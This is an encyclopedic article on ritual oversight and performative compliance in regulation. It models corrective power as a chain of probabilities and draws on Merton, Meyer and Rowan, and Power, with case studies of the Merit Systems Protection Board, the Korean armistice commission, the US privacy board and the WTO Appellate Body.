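# Performative compliance and ritual oversight in regulation

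## What oversight is for and when it counts as ritual

Oversight is ritual when a body keeps producing inspections, audits, reports or approvals but has little or no power left to change the conduct it checks. In performative compliance, an organisation makes a show of following a rule without changing what the rule's makers wanted to change. Sociologists and legal scholars have studied both since the 1930s, in areas including nursing homes and employment law, mostly under the names ritualism, decoupling and symbolic compliance.

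The US Merit Systems Protection Board is an unusually clear case of ritual oversight. The board hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers, who believe their agency wrongly dismissed or mistreated them. It needs two of its three members to decide a case, but from January 2017 it had only one, Mark Robbins. WHYY's *Memos to nobody*, an Associated Press story from late 2018, describes his working day. He read case files, annotated them, recorded a legal opinion on each, put the files in a cardboard box and carried the box to an empty room. He had done this 1,520 times. Robbins knew that his votes could never count because any new board would have to start afresh.

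On February 28, 2019, with his term about to end, Robbins told a House subcommittee that the backlog had passed 1,900 petitions (*Prepared Statement of Mark A. Robbins*, 2019). Staff attorneys had reviewed them and drafted decisions, but the Merit Systems Protection Board had issued none. The board regained its quorum in March 2022, when the backlog was nearly 4,000 cases, according to Ballotpedia's *Merit Systems Protection Board*. By April 2025 the board was down to one member again, according to its *FAQs Absence of Board Quorum* (2025).

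### The oversight loop

An oversight body is an organisation whose job is to check the conduct of another, the overseen party. Its work forms a loop of seven steps, which can be illustrated by an inspectorate that checks what a chemical plant discharges into a river. The inspectors need *access*, meaning both the right and the practical ability to reach the outfall and take a sample. They compare the sample with a *standard*, in this case a maximum concentration, and reach a *finding*, for example that the discharge is at three times the limit. An inspector records the finding in a *report* and sends it to someone with authority, who makes a *decision* about whether it calls for a response. A response requires a *remedy*, an action the authority can take, such as ordering new filters, imposing a fine or withdrawing the permit. The last step is *follow-up*, in which the inspector returns to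 sample the water again.

Outsiders mostly see the reports, because oversight bodies publish and count them. A decision that nobody made leaves much less of a trace. The loop can therefore break at almost any point while the reports continue. At the Merit Systems Protection Board, it broke at the decision. The neutral commission that supervises the Korean armistice met for the 3,000th time in 2007, although North Korea had not recognised the armistice since 1991 (Stars and Stripes, *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting*, 2007).

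The oversight body need not supply the remedy. A relying party, meaning anyone who acts on the report or approval, can do so. If a bank reads the inspectorate's report and refuses the plant a loan until it installs the filters, the bank has supplied the remedy, even though the inspectorate cannot fine anyone. An advisory body without sanctions may therefore correct a good deal, as long as someone with leverage reads its reports.

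### Corrective power as a chain of probabilities

Corrective power is the ability of oversight to change the conduct it checks, through a remedy or through the expectation of one. For the part that works through remedies, a product of four probabilities gives a rough measure:

P(correction) = P(detection) × P(reporting, given detection) × P(action, given a report) × P(change, given action)

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so the multiplication holds whether or not the steps are independent of one another. Suppose that the four values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. These figures are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic:

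0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18

Out of 100 violations, inspectors detect 80 and report 72. The authority acts on 36 of those, and 18 end in changed conduct. None of the success rates at these four steps (80%, 90%, 50% and 50%) looks disgraceful on its own, but together they leave 82 violations uncorrected.

The product also shows where improvement would help most. Perfect detection would raise the result from 0.18 to 0.225, while certain action on every report would raise it to 0.36. If the probability of action is zero, the product is zero, so raising detection from 0.8 to 1 adds nothing. Robbins's attorneys could have read every petition twice without helping a single appellant. A body in that position can buy better instruments, train more inspectors and truthfully announce wider coverage each year without gaining any corrective power.

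"Change" must be defined strictly here. If an agency counts a case as corrected once the plant submits a new discharge policy, the last factor will look high even if the river stays as dirty as before.

The product leaves out deterrence, which is correction in advance. A firm that weighs its gain from a violation against the likely penalty will hold back when

P(penalty) × size of penalty > gain

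With the invented figures, the probability of a penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, if every action is a fine. A violation worth $100,000 is then unprofitable only if the fine exceeds about $278,000. If the authority never acts, the violation remains profitable however large the fine is.

Deterrence can be most of what an oversight body achieves. Suppose 100 firms would break a rule if nobody checked, and the prospect of a penalty deters 90 of them. Ten violations remain, and at a rate of 0.18 the authority corrects about two. Counting only corrections puts the body's effect at two, when it is really about 92. If the prospect of a penalty deterred every firm, the body would have succeeded completely and its inspectors would find nothing, but they would also find nothing if they never looked in the right place. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the firms' conduct separately, not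 just counting findings.

Firms respond to what they believe about the chance of a penalty, and those beliefs can be out of date. An inspectorate that has lost its power to fine may still deter firms until they notice, while one that has just regained the power may deter nobody until it has issued a few fines.

### Ritualism

*Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) classified how people adapt to society by whether they accept its goals and whether they accept its approved means of reaching them. Merton was writing mainly about economic life, where the goal was wealth. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a long comparative study of nursing-home regulation in the United States, England and Australia, applied the scheme to regulated organisations, replacing society's goals with the regulator's aims and society's approved means with those set out in official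 standards.

| Adaptation | Goal | Approved means | In an organisation under regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | accepts | accepts | shares the regulator's aim and follows the recommended path |
| Innovation | accepts | rejects | pursues the same aim by a new route |
| Ritualism | abandons | accepts | follows the path and loses sight of the aim |
| Retreatism | rejects | rejects | gives up on both |
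| Rebellion | replaces | replaces | switches to other aims and other methods |

Merton's ritualist has given up the goal "as beyond one's reach" but keeps conforming. In a whole group, he wrote, people forget the original purposes and adhere almost obsessively to the prescribed conduct. He added in a footnote that a mythology may grow up around the routine, so that it still appears to be a means to something. Braithwaite and colleagues similarly define regulatory ritualism as accepting the institutional means for securing regulatory goals while losing all focus on the goals. The varieties they describe include writing a new rule instead of solving the problem, and following a protocol even when it makes the outcome worse.

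Ritualism in this sense is an attitude, which may not match the effect of the oversight. Robbins had not given up the goal. He left notes on the cases for the successors he expected, and kept voting in the hope that the agency would one day work again. His part of the oversight was ritual only in its effect. Conversely, a bored inspector who has forgotten what the checklist is for may still keep a district in order, provided the checklist covers the real hazard and every failed item leads to a fine. Whether oversight has become ritual depends on its power to correct problems, and the sincerity of the people doing it is weak evidence either way.

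### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Organisational sociologists use the term decoupling when an organisation's practice doesn't match its formal structure, or when its practice doesn't produce the result it wants. For decades they studied mainly the gap between policy and practice, as when a company adopts a safety policy and carries on as before. Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed that research in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and argued that it had obscured a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which a company carries out its policy faithfully but doesn't get the intended result. They also argued that when the link between activity and outcome is hard to see, monitoring and evaluating the activity makes organisations more complex internally, keeps them in perpetual reform and often draws resources away from their core goals.

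An inspector who finds that practice does not match policy can demand that it does. This does little to close the gap between means and ends, and Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that it can widen that gap. Wijen's example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as those used to label timber, fish or coffee. Buyers cannot see how distant producers behave, so producers are strongly tempted to adopt the label and ignore the rules. The standards' designers respond with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to follow them. But local practices vary and causes are hard to disentangle, which makes cheating hard to spot and also makes uniform rules a poor fit. Strict enforcement leaves producers little freedom to adapt, so compliance rises but may not benefit the forest or the fishery.

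Wijen did not test his conceptual argument on data. Some of the studies of sustainability standards he cites report benefits, while others report modest effects, no effect, or even harm. These mixed results are roughly what one would expect if the standards suit some settings and not others, but they would also fit differences in how well the schemes police their members.

A related idea from the sociology of law is symbolic compliance, in which outward signs of obedience come to be treated as obedience itself. US employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by adopting grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations rule* that such structures became symbolic indicators of compliance, first within organisations and eventually in judges' reasoning. They call this process legal endogeneity because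 the law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it governs.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, ran a logistic regression on a representative sample of federal opinions in employment-discrimination cases from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of compliance structures in deciding whether discrimination had occurred. Some of that association may run the other way, since a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may cite the employer's handbook as a convenient reason to reject it. Even so, the judges in these cases took the existence of a procedure as proof that it worked.

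A symbolic structure can still be useful. An employer may set up a complaints office purely for show, but employees may then bring it complaints that somebody has to answer. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research.

### Two senses of "performative"

In everyday use, a performative gesture is a show put on for an audience, and "performative compliance" uses the word in that sense. The philosopher J. L. Austin used it differently in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), where a performative utterance does something by being said. When a person names a ship while smashing a bottle against it, or offers a bet of sixpence on tomorrow's rain, the words are the act, or the leading part of it, rather than a description of it, and they are neither true nor false. They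 work only in appropriate circumstances, and very often other people have to do something as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a sleeper who mumbles a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower but, being asleep, promises nothing.

Licences, certificates and rulings are performatives in Austin's sense. When an official signs a plant's licence, the plant may lawfully open. Robbins's opinions lacked this kind of effect because there was no second member in office to agree with them; with that agreement, the same words would have settled the case. An official who has full authority but signs without looking fails in a different way. The signature still makes the plant's opening lawful, but it is also performative in the everyday sense, a show of oversight that corrects nothing.

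### Corruption, capture and weakness

Corruption involves selling a decision, as when an inspector finds an illegal discharge, takes money and leaves the finding out of the report. Ritual oversight requires no payment or lie, and Robbins's files contained neither. Bribery is even a sign that the regulator has some corrective power, since few firms would pay to escape a fine that could never be imposed.

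Capture occurs when an industry steers its oversight body, or the policy behind it, towards the industry's own interests. A captured body can still be powerful. A licensing board controlled by established firms, for example, may use real remedies to keep out every newcomer. Capture concerns whose interests direct a body's power, so it differs from ritual oversight, in which the body has hardly any power.

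Australia's experience with nursing homes suggests that capture and ritualism can vary separately. Braithwaite and colleagues found that nursing home regulation had a "formidable revolving door" at the end of the 1980s, but that capture explained very little of what the regulators did. In the 1990s industry lobbying did capture the policy process, and for some years the government dismantled enforcement and gave up unannounced inspections. Advocates, unions and the press fought back, and the government reversed most of the cuts. Ritualism persisted in much of the work that homes did to show "continuous improvement".

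Ritual oversight differs only in degree from weak oversight that still corrects a little. If the chance of action in the earlier example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the product would fall to 0.018, meaning that about two violations in a hundred would be corrected. That is a poor record, but correcting two may be worthwhile where the violations are dangerous, and better detection would increase the number. Formal penalties are also an incomplete measure of an oversight body's strength. Braithwaite and colleagues found that informal praise from inspectors helped to explain which Australian nursing homes had improved two years later.

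The Merit Systems Protection Board's review of petitions had lost its corrective power, and "ritual" describes that function much better than it describes the whole agency. The board's administrative judges kept hearing cases under authority it had delegated while it still had a quorum, and they issued more than 11,000 initial decisions in the two years when Robbins was its only member. Employees who lost could go straight to a federal court, although that was expensive and most of them had no lawyer. Congress had also changed the law in 2017 so that a single member could extend the stays that give investigators more time to look into retaliation against whistleblowers.

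### Emptiness on either side

Performative compliance and ritual oversight often occur together, but neither implies the other. A firm may write a safety policy purely for display, but the oversight is still real if an inspector asks to see the machinery, finds a guard missing and shuts the line. Conversely, a firm may run a safe plant because its engineers care about safety or its insurer insists on it, while the official inspector signs the form without going inside. The inspectorate may well take credit for the plant's good record, although the record would be the same if the inspectorate closed.

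The second arrangement is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong until the firm changes owners or insurers. When compliance and oversight are both empty rituals, each side can supply the paperwork the other needs. At one American nursing home, management met a demand for care goals with entries such as "smoking in the room only three days a week." The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but a lawyer's grilling in another case had left them too worn down to press the matter.

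## Bodies that kept reporting after losing access, members or a remedy

Robbins's unfinished cases stayed in a room in Washington, but other oversight bodies still release their work after losing access, members or a remedy. The armistice commission in Korea can no longer inspect the North. A US surveillance watchdog with five seats has had one member since early 2025. World Trade Organization panels still issue rulings, but a losing state can suspend them by filing an appeal that nobody is there to hear.

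### Korea: a commission without access to the North

The armistice of July 27, 1953 allowed each side in the Korean War to rotate its troops and replace worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles and guns one for one, but not to add to them. Four countries that had not fought in the war agreed to check this through the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The United Nations Command, the US-led force on the southern side, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Switzerland resolved to send about 150 people, according to the Swiss Armed Forces' *NNSC* (2025).

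The armistice gave the commission twenty inspection teams. Ten sat at ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and the other ten were available to investigate reported violations elsewhere. The commission's members found it hard to agree on findings because each side had nominated half of them. The commission could check compliance with the armistice and report violations, but it never had the power to remedy them. It passed its findings to the Military Armistice Commission, where officers from the two opposing sides had to settle any violation between themselves.

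The inspections lasted less than three years. The UN Command accused North Korea of bringing in new weapons out of the inspectors' sight, and in June 1956 it made the teams leave the ports in the South. The teams in the North also withdrew, and the whole commission retreated to the demilitarised zone on the border. A year later the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons. From then on the commission worked largely from what the two sides told it about their own troop movements. The UN Command, which ended the inspections, still hosts the commission today.

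North Korea ended its remaining participation in the commission in the 1990s. It expelled the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, after Czechoslovakia split in two, and the Polish delegation in 1995, according to Reuters' *Cow bells in the DMZ*. North Korea then stopped recognising the commission.

The commission's Swiss and Swedish officers carried on. When Reuters visited in the spring of 2016, they were meeting every week in a hut that straddles the border and leaving the minutes for the North Koreans in a wooden mailbox. "Since May 1995, they've never emptied that pigeon hole," said Major General Urs Gerber, head of the Swiss delegation, who had just chaired the 3,500th meeting. At one meeting a week, about a thousand sets of minutes had gone uncollected. The officers emptied the box themselves every few months so that it wouldn't overflow. Gerber said the North Koreans argued that they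 could not take mail from an organisation that did not exist. North Korea has described the armistice as "long defunct" and the commission as "forgotten in history".

The commission does have work in the South, where ten officers, five from each country, were still stationed in July 2025. According to the Swiss Armed Forces, they inspect observation posts, guard posts and weapon positions, watch military exercises and investigate suspected ceasefire violations. They also lecture South Korean front-line units on the armistice. In the South, the overseen party lets the observers in, and the United Nations Command has the authority to change an exercise if they object. How much they change in practice is harder to establish, because Reuters reported that they make sure the exercises comply with the armistice but gave no example of an exercise that had to be altered.

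The two generals' first argument for staying was that the commission's mandate comes from the armistice, not from any government. Gerber thought that only a peace treaty or a war would end its work. The commission is also the only independent military body on the peninsula. North Korea calls the annual US–South Korean exercises preparation for an attack, while the participants call them defensive, so a neutral witness has some value to third countries trying to judge. But North Korea, which has the most reason to want that witness, refuses to read the commission's minutes, and no independent body checks the North's compliance with the armistice. The commission therefore has almost no chance of detecting a violation in the North, however well it inspects the South.

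### The US privacy board: one member out of five

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews US counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. The 9/11 Commission recommended such a board, and at full strength it produced influential reports on several secret surveillance programmes, according to Senator Wyden's office (2025). The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

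The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has never been able to order an intelligence agency to do anything. Its members can read classified material and tell Congress, the president and the public what they find, and Congress can supply the remedy. In 2023 the board reported on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The government also collects those foreigners' communications with Americans, and FBI staff can search the stored messages for a particular American. Congress tightened the rules on those searches in 2024. The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board to resign* notes that Congress did not require court approval before such searches, a proposal on which the board had split along party lines.

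#### The loss of the quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had four members in January 2025, and the term of its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was about to end, which would have left three. On January 21 the White House personnel office emailed two other Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and the administration fired them, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Beth Williams, a Republican, became the only member.

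The board had prepared for a shortage of members three months earlier, while it still had a quorum. PCLOB's policy, *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), lets staff continue projects that a full board had opened. They may request documents, hold interviews and publish a "Staff Report" if the remaining members approve unanimously and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it. If only one member remains, that member's approval is enough. If none remain, the staff may not issue oversight reports.

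Without a quorum, nobody can issue advice or a report in the board's name, or ask the attorney general for a subpoena. Instead of the usual semi-annual report, staff send Congress a short statement that the board has no quorum. The board also cannot open new projects, so it works through subjects that its former members chose. A surveillance programme that began in the summer of 2025 could not become a board project, although Williams may still examine it and publish a paper in her own official capacity.

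Two weeks after the firings, Williams (2025) defended the board's continued work in a speech, *Keynote with Beth Williams*. "We are open for business," she said, noting that the board had been short of members before. One Republican led it in 2017 and 2018, and two Democrats were its only members in 2021 and 2022, when the staff still produced recommendations on a CIA programme. She argued that the new policy left the board better equipped than it had been in those periods. When Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked whether a president's power to fire members at will would undermine their independence, she declined to comment on personnel decisions. The earlier shortages are a fair precedent for the staff's ability to keep working, but a weaker one for independence, because the last remaining member now works under a president who has just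 fired the others.

#### The 2026 report on Section 702

The largest test of the policy came on April 2, 2026, less than three weeks before the surveillance power was due to expire. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is a staff report on what had changed since 2023. The full board had approved the project in December 2024. Staff received briefings from the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies, and a large amount of classified material, so the board had kept its access. Staff sent a longer, classified version to the White House, the agencies and Congress.

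The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms appeared to be working, but cautioned that there was too little data for a full evaluation. From April to November 2024, the first months after the reforms, 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules. That rate covers only months when the board had a quorum.

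The staff's summary described a steep decline in searches, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, or about 87%. The intelligence agencies' annual transparency report, published the same day, also included the 2024 figure of 5,518, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Change on the year before |
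|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34% |

Both descriptions are accurate, because searches have collapsed since 2023 but risen by a third since 2024. The choice of starting year matters because the staff warned that some of the decline might come from paperwork, audit fatigue and agents' fear of punishment for a mistake, and that agents who avoided justified searches could miss threats. The recent rise does not contradict that warning, since it started from so low a base, but a reader who has only the first and last figures would not know there was a rise to explain.

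The staff also reported that FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These totals don't show how many searches were improper, because that depends on the reasons for each one.

Critics attacked the report's authorship more than its figures. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns, and Laperruque called it "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden told Nextgov that Williams had called for more warrantless spying on Americans. His description goes further than the passage on missed threats, which concerns searches "where appropriate". Williams's record does not fully fit the charge of hostility. In 2023 she and another Republican member, Richard DiZinno, wrote a long separate statement that heavily criticised the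 FBI and proposed major reforms. A board spokesperson replied that the agency was still producing "professional staff reports" under rules that a full board had adopted.

The reply addresses whether the board was allowed to publish, but it does not replace the argument among members that used to happen before and after a report. In 2023, readers could compare the majority's case for court approval with the statement by Williams and DiZinno and choose between them. In 2026, they had no such choice because nobody on the board could write a dissent.

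Congress could still act on the report, but unrelated politics seems to have decided what happened next. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after President Trump tried to tie its renewal to a voting bill, according to Techdirt. The renewal was still deadlocked in July, when the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the new director of national intelligence. *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (CBS News, 2026) reported that his confirmation might break the deadlock. European officials also have a stake in the board, because the EU-US data agreement relies partly on its independence.

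#### The lawsuit

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled the firings unlawful and ordered their reinstatement. Six weeks later, on July 1, the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal. The statute contains no explicit limit on the president's power to remove members, and in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) the court would infer one only for a body that decides cases. The privacy board analyses and advises but does not decide cases, which on the court's reasoning made its members easier to fire.

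The two men argued that removing them would leave the board without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about other agencies, including the Merit Systems Protection Board, and had still kept the fired officials out of office during the litigation.

The appeals court then put the case on hold in October 2025 to await a Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled in that case that the president may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The privacy board's case was apparently still open in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court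 to side with the fired members.

A court win would no longer restore the board's three-member quorum. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the law let him stay on for at most one more year, until January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but if the court reinstated him, he and Williams would be the only members. Only new appointments, which the president makes with the Senate's consent, could restore the quorum.

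### The World Trade Organization: rulings without a remedy

When one member state of the World Trade Organization (WTO) believes that another has broken the trade rules, it can take the dispute to a panel, usually of three experts, who hear both sides and issue a report. All the member states, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, then adopt the report unless every one of them agrees to reject it. Since the winner would have to join in the rejection, adoption is practically automatic. The remedy is the threat of retaliation, usually higher tariffs on the loser's exports, which the winner can ask for permission to impose if the loser does not comply within a reasonable time.

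Either side can first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. Three members hear each appeal. New appointments need consensus among the member states, so any one government can block them, and the United States blocked all of them from 2017. The terms of two of the last three members ended on December 10, 2019, which left too few to hear a new appeal. The last member's term ended on November 30, 2020.

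The panels kept working, but the WTO's rules forbid adopting a panel report until any appeal is complete, and they made no provision for an Appellate Body with no members. A losing government can therefore suspend the ruling against it indefinitely by filing an appeal, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". In December 2022, a panel upheld the European Union's complaint against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and the Indonesian government appealed about a week later, in the same month. The United States appealed rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs the following month.

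About thirty appeals were waiting in 2025, but that number is only a rough measure of the damage. Some of those disputes have since been settled or no longer matter, and others were never counted because a government saw no point in bringing a complaint that the other side could stall by appealing.

In the probability chain, the panels still detect and report violations, but the government they rule against can now block action by appealing. Some governments choose not to. In December 2021, for example, the United States let the WTO adopt a ruling against its duties on Spanish olives. When the loser does appeal, the winning government can still quote the report in negotiations, and lawyers can borrow its reasoning in later disputes, but the report can no longer lead to permission to retaliate.

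The United States defends the blockade as a remedy against an Appellate Body that had exceeded its powers. US officials under presidents of both parties complained that its members created obligations no government had agreed to, treated their own past rulings as binding precedent and missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. More than 130 member states have backed a proposal to start filling the seats, which the United States has refused at meeting after meeting. Even a government that accepts the American criticisms has reason to object to the result, because the veto protects every losing state, whatever the merits of its case.

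#### The substitute

In 2020 a group of members, including the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and Australia, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a way around the empty tribunal. It uses an existing clause in the WTO's rules that lets two governments send a dispute to arbitration if both agree, and participants agree in advance. When one of them wants to appeal, it asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before the report's formal circulation, which prevents an appeal to the empty tribunal. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten then review the legal questions, normally within 90 days. Their award binds both sides, and if the loser does not comply, the winner can seek permission to retaliate, as before.

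The arrangement restores the remedy only between governments that have joined. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, but the United States, India and Indonesia were still outside it that year. By the end of July 2025 arbitrators had issued only two awards under it, one on Colombia's duties on frozen fries and one on Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The arrangement may have more effect than the number of awards suggests. A participant that knows it cannot block a panel's report by appealing to an Appellate Body with no members has more reason to settle or accept the report, and neither outcome produces an award.

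A 2021 law also lets the European Union impose its own trade measures on governments outside the arrangement that lose before a panel and then appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. This gives the Union's panel victories some force again, but it depends on the size of the European market. A small exporting country with the same ruling could do little to a large one.

### Which losses outsiders could see

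The WTO's loss was the easiest to see. The terms of its Appellate Body members ended on published dates, and each appeal to the now empty body is a public filing. Almost every such appeal affects a government that knows it won its case and has lawyers and diplomats to complain.

Outsiders had a more confusing picture of the commission in Korea. The UN Command announced the end of the inspections, and the expulsion of two delegations was public. But the commission's meeting count rose by one every week, both before and after these events, so anyone who tracked only that count could have missed every change in its access since 1953. The best sign of its standing with North Korea was the condition of a mailbox, which outsiders learned about because a general described it to a reporter.

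The privacy board's vacancies are easy to see, because the number of members is public and the 2024 policy requires staff to disclose on each report that no quorum approved it. Neither the panels nor the Korean commission has needed to adopt this safeguard. But the people the board protects are poorly placed to complain about what it fails to do. Americans seldom find out that an FBI agent has searched their messages, and nobody can identify the investigation that three members would have opened in 2025.

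By September 2026 the government had missed a legal deadline to declassify an opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that reviews the Section 702 programme, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. At the end of October, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of misusing the programme and breaking the law to hide it, in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* While the opinion stays secret, the public cannot tell whether the judges found something the board's staff had missed in April or something that began afterwards, when the board could no longer open a new inquiry.

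## Why the reports continue

An oversight body that loses its power to correct usually keeps its staff, budget and legal duties, so it can continue producing reports for years. This doesn't explain why outsiders keep paying for the reports and accepting them. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave an influential answer in the 1970s, in a general theory of organisations with many examples from schools.

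### Structures that outsiders expect

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why formal structure, such as departments, job titles and written procedures, had spread if it did not coordinate the work. Sociologists had long assumed that coordination was its purpose, but researchers kept finding organisations in which staff often broke the rules, nobody carried out the decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything.

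Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations keep up such practices because outsiders expect them. Laws, professional training and public opinion create expectations about what a responsible organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations "myths" because people assume they are valuable without checking whether they work, though they may. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings money and some protection from awkward questions, while one that does not looks negligent. This is why a company needs No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them. It may also commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or understands, because they reassure investors and allow managers to show that they followed a prudent procedure if the plan fails.

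The expected structure often fits the work badly, because general rules don't suit every case and different outsiders want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan list four ways of dealing with this, each with a drawback. An organisation can refuse the expected structure and lose support, or cut itself off from outsiders. It can admit that its structure does not work, which for an oversight body without a remedy would mean reporting that its findings change nothing. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangements are no good. Decoupling avoids all four drawbacks, because the organisation keeps the structure but does not let it govern the daily work.

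That arrangement lasts only while nobody looks closely. People avoid looking by following what Meyer and Rowan call the "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Managers delegate to professionals and trust their credentials. Organisations also choose goals that results can hardly contradict. Hospitals, for example, aim to "treat" patients rather than cure them. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices cooperate because they find it easier to ask whether a school is accredited than to find out what its pupils have learned.

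An inspectorate can both supply this confidence and benefit from it. Its certificate lets a factory's customers stop asking about the factory. The inspectorate also has its own reputation to protect, so it has reason to hope that nobody asks what its inspections changed.

Meyer and Rowan did not think any of this had to be dishonest. They argued that staff who commit to the façade also commit to making things work behind it, often by informal means that the rules do not allow. They took no position on whether such organisations serve society worse than tightly controlled ones.

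### What would count against the theory

A theory about keeping up appearances can explain almost any observation, so it needs predictions that could prove false. Meyer and Rowan proposed several. A personnel department should do much more to help an organisation survive where people expect organisations to have one than it does elsewhere. Banks should offer larger loans to firms whose plans include econometric projections than to otherwise identical firms, and the difference should be greater in societies where such projections are standard. Managers who face many outside expectations should spend more time on the organisation's image and less on coordinating its work.

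If Meyer and Rowan's theory applies to oversight, a body's budget should depend more on whether it publishes the expected reports than on whether anyone's conduct improved. Ritual should also be more common where results are hard to see. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which customers and governments can inspect and discredit, with a high school graduate, who is harder to discredit through legal action. By the same reasoning, lift inspectors should fall into ritual less often than inspectors of corporate ethics. It would count against the theory if legislatures regularly closed bodies that could show no effect, or if bodies with good results but unconventional structures did as well as conventional ones.

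Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations of this type would keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum, but over the following decades inspection spread through the schools, hospitals and universities they had in mind. They also wrote that such organisations make inspection ceremonial. A boom in ceremonial inspection would therefore fit the theory, but only if researchers have an independent way to tell ceremonial inspection from substantive inspection. Without one, no amount of inspection could count against the theory.

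Research on university rankings is harder to explain by decoupling. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools, where many staff thought the rankings crude. The accounting scholar Michael Power points out that the schools tied their work more closely to the ranked figures, such as data on graduates' job placement, even though decoupling would have been the obvious defence (Power 2019, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*).

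Meyer and Rowan's theory also works less well when nobody believes that the reports matter. Nobody read Mark Robbins's opinions, so they could not have impressed anyone, and governments at the World Trade Organization know that the loser can stall a panel's ruling.

### Why failed audits lead to more audits

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) tried to explain the growth in checking that Meyer and Rowan had not expected. From the 1980s, British governments handed the running of public services to agencies, schools and hospitals, and wanted assurance from a distance that the money was well spent. Ministers and voters wanted to know whether teaching was good or care was effective, but auditors could answer only much narrower questions, often about an organisation's own control systems. Their audits reliably gave comfort, because people relying on the audit could stop worrying once somebody qualified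 had looked, even if the auditor had not looked at the right thing.

Power argued that when an audit misses a disaster, it more often increases the demand for auditing than destroys that comfort. People can conclude either that auditing cannot detect such problems or that this auditor did a bad job. The second is much easier to act on, and the usual response is tighter standards and further checks.

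*Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* describes a similar loop in public services. A government devolves a service and judges its managers by performance indicators. The managers concentrate on the indicators and lose touch with front-line work. When the service fails, the government blames the workforce or a lack of competition and orders more of the same reform. Shore and Wright, both anthropologists, also point to vested interests. The four largest accounting firms now earn most of their revenue from advisory work, and governments rely on them for help in drafting policy. Commercial interest explains the firms' behaviour well, but it is a weaker explanation of why people inside schools and charities welcome audits and extend them beyond what any rule demands.

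Power later took up three criticisms of his own thesis in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024). The first was that his evidence came mainly from the United Kingdom. The second was that he was "sampling on the dependent variable" by studying places where auditing had expanded and caused trouble, which cannot show how often auditing expands without harm or fails to expand at all. The third was that he had no mechanism to explain how auditing keeps going inside an organisation. He had already asked in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022) whether the thesis needed adjusting for digital surveillance, which blurs the line between accounting and security.

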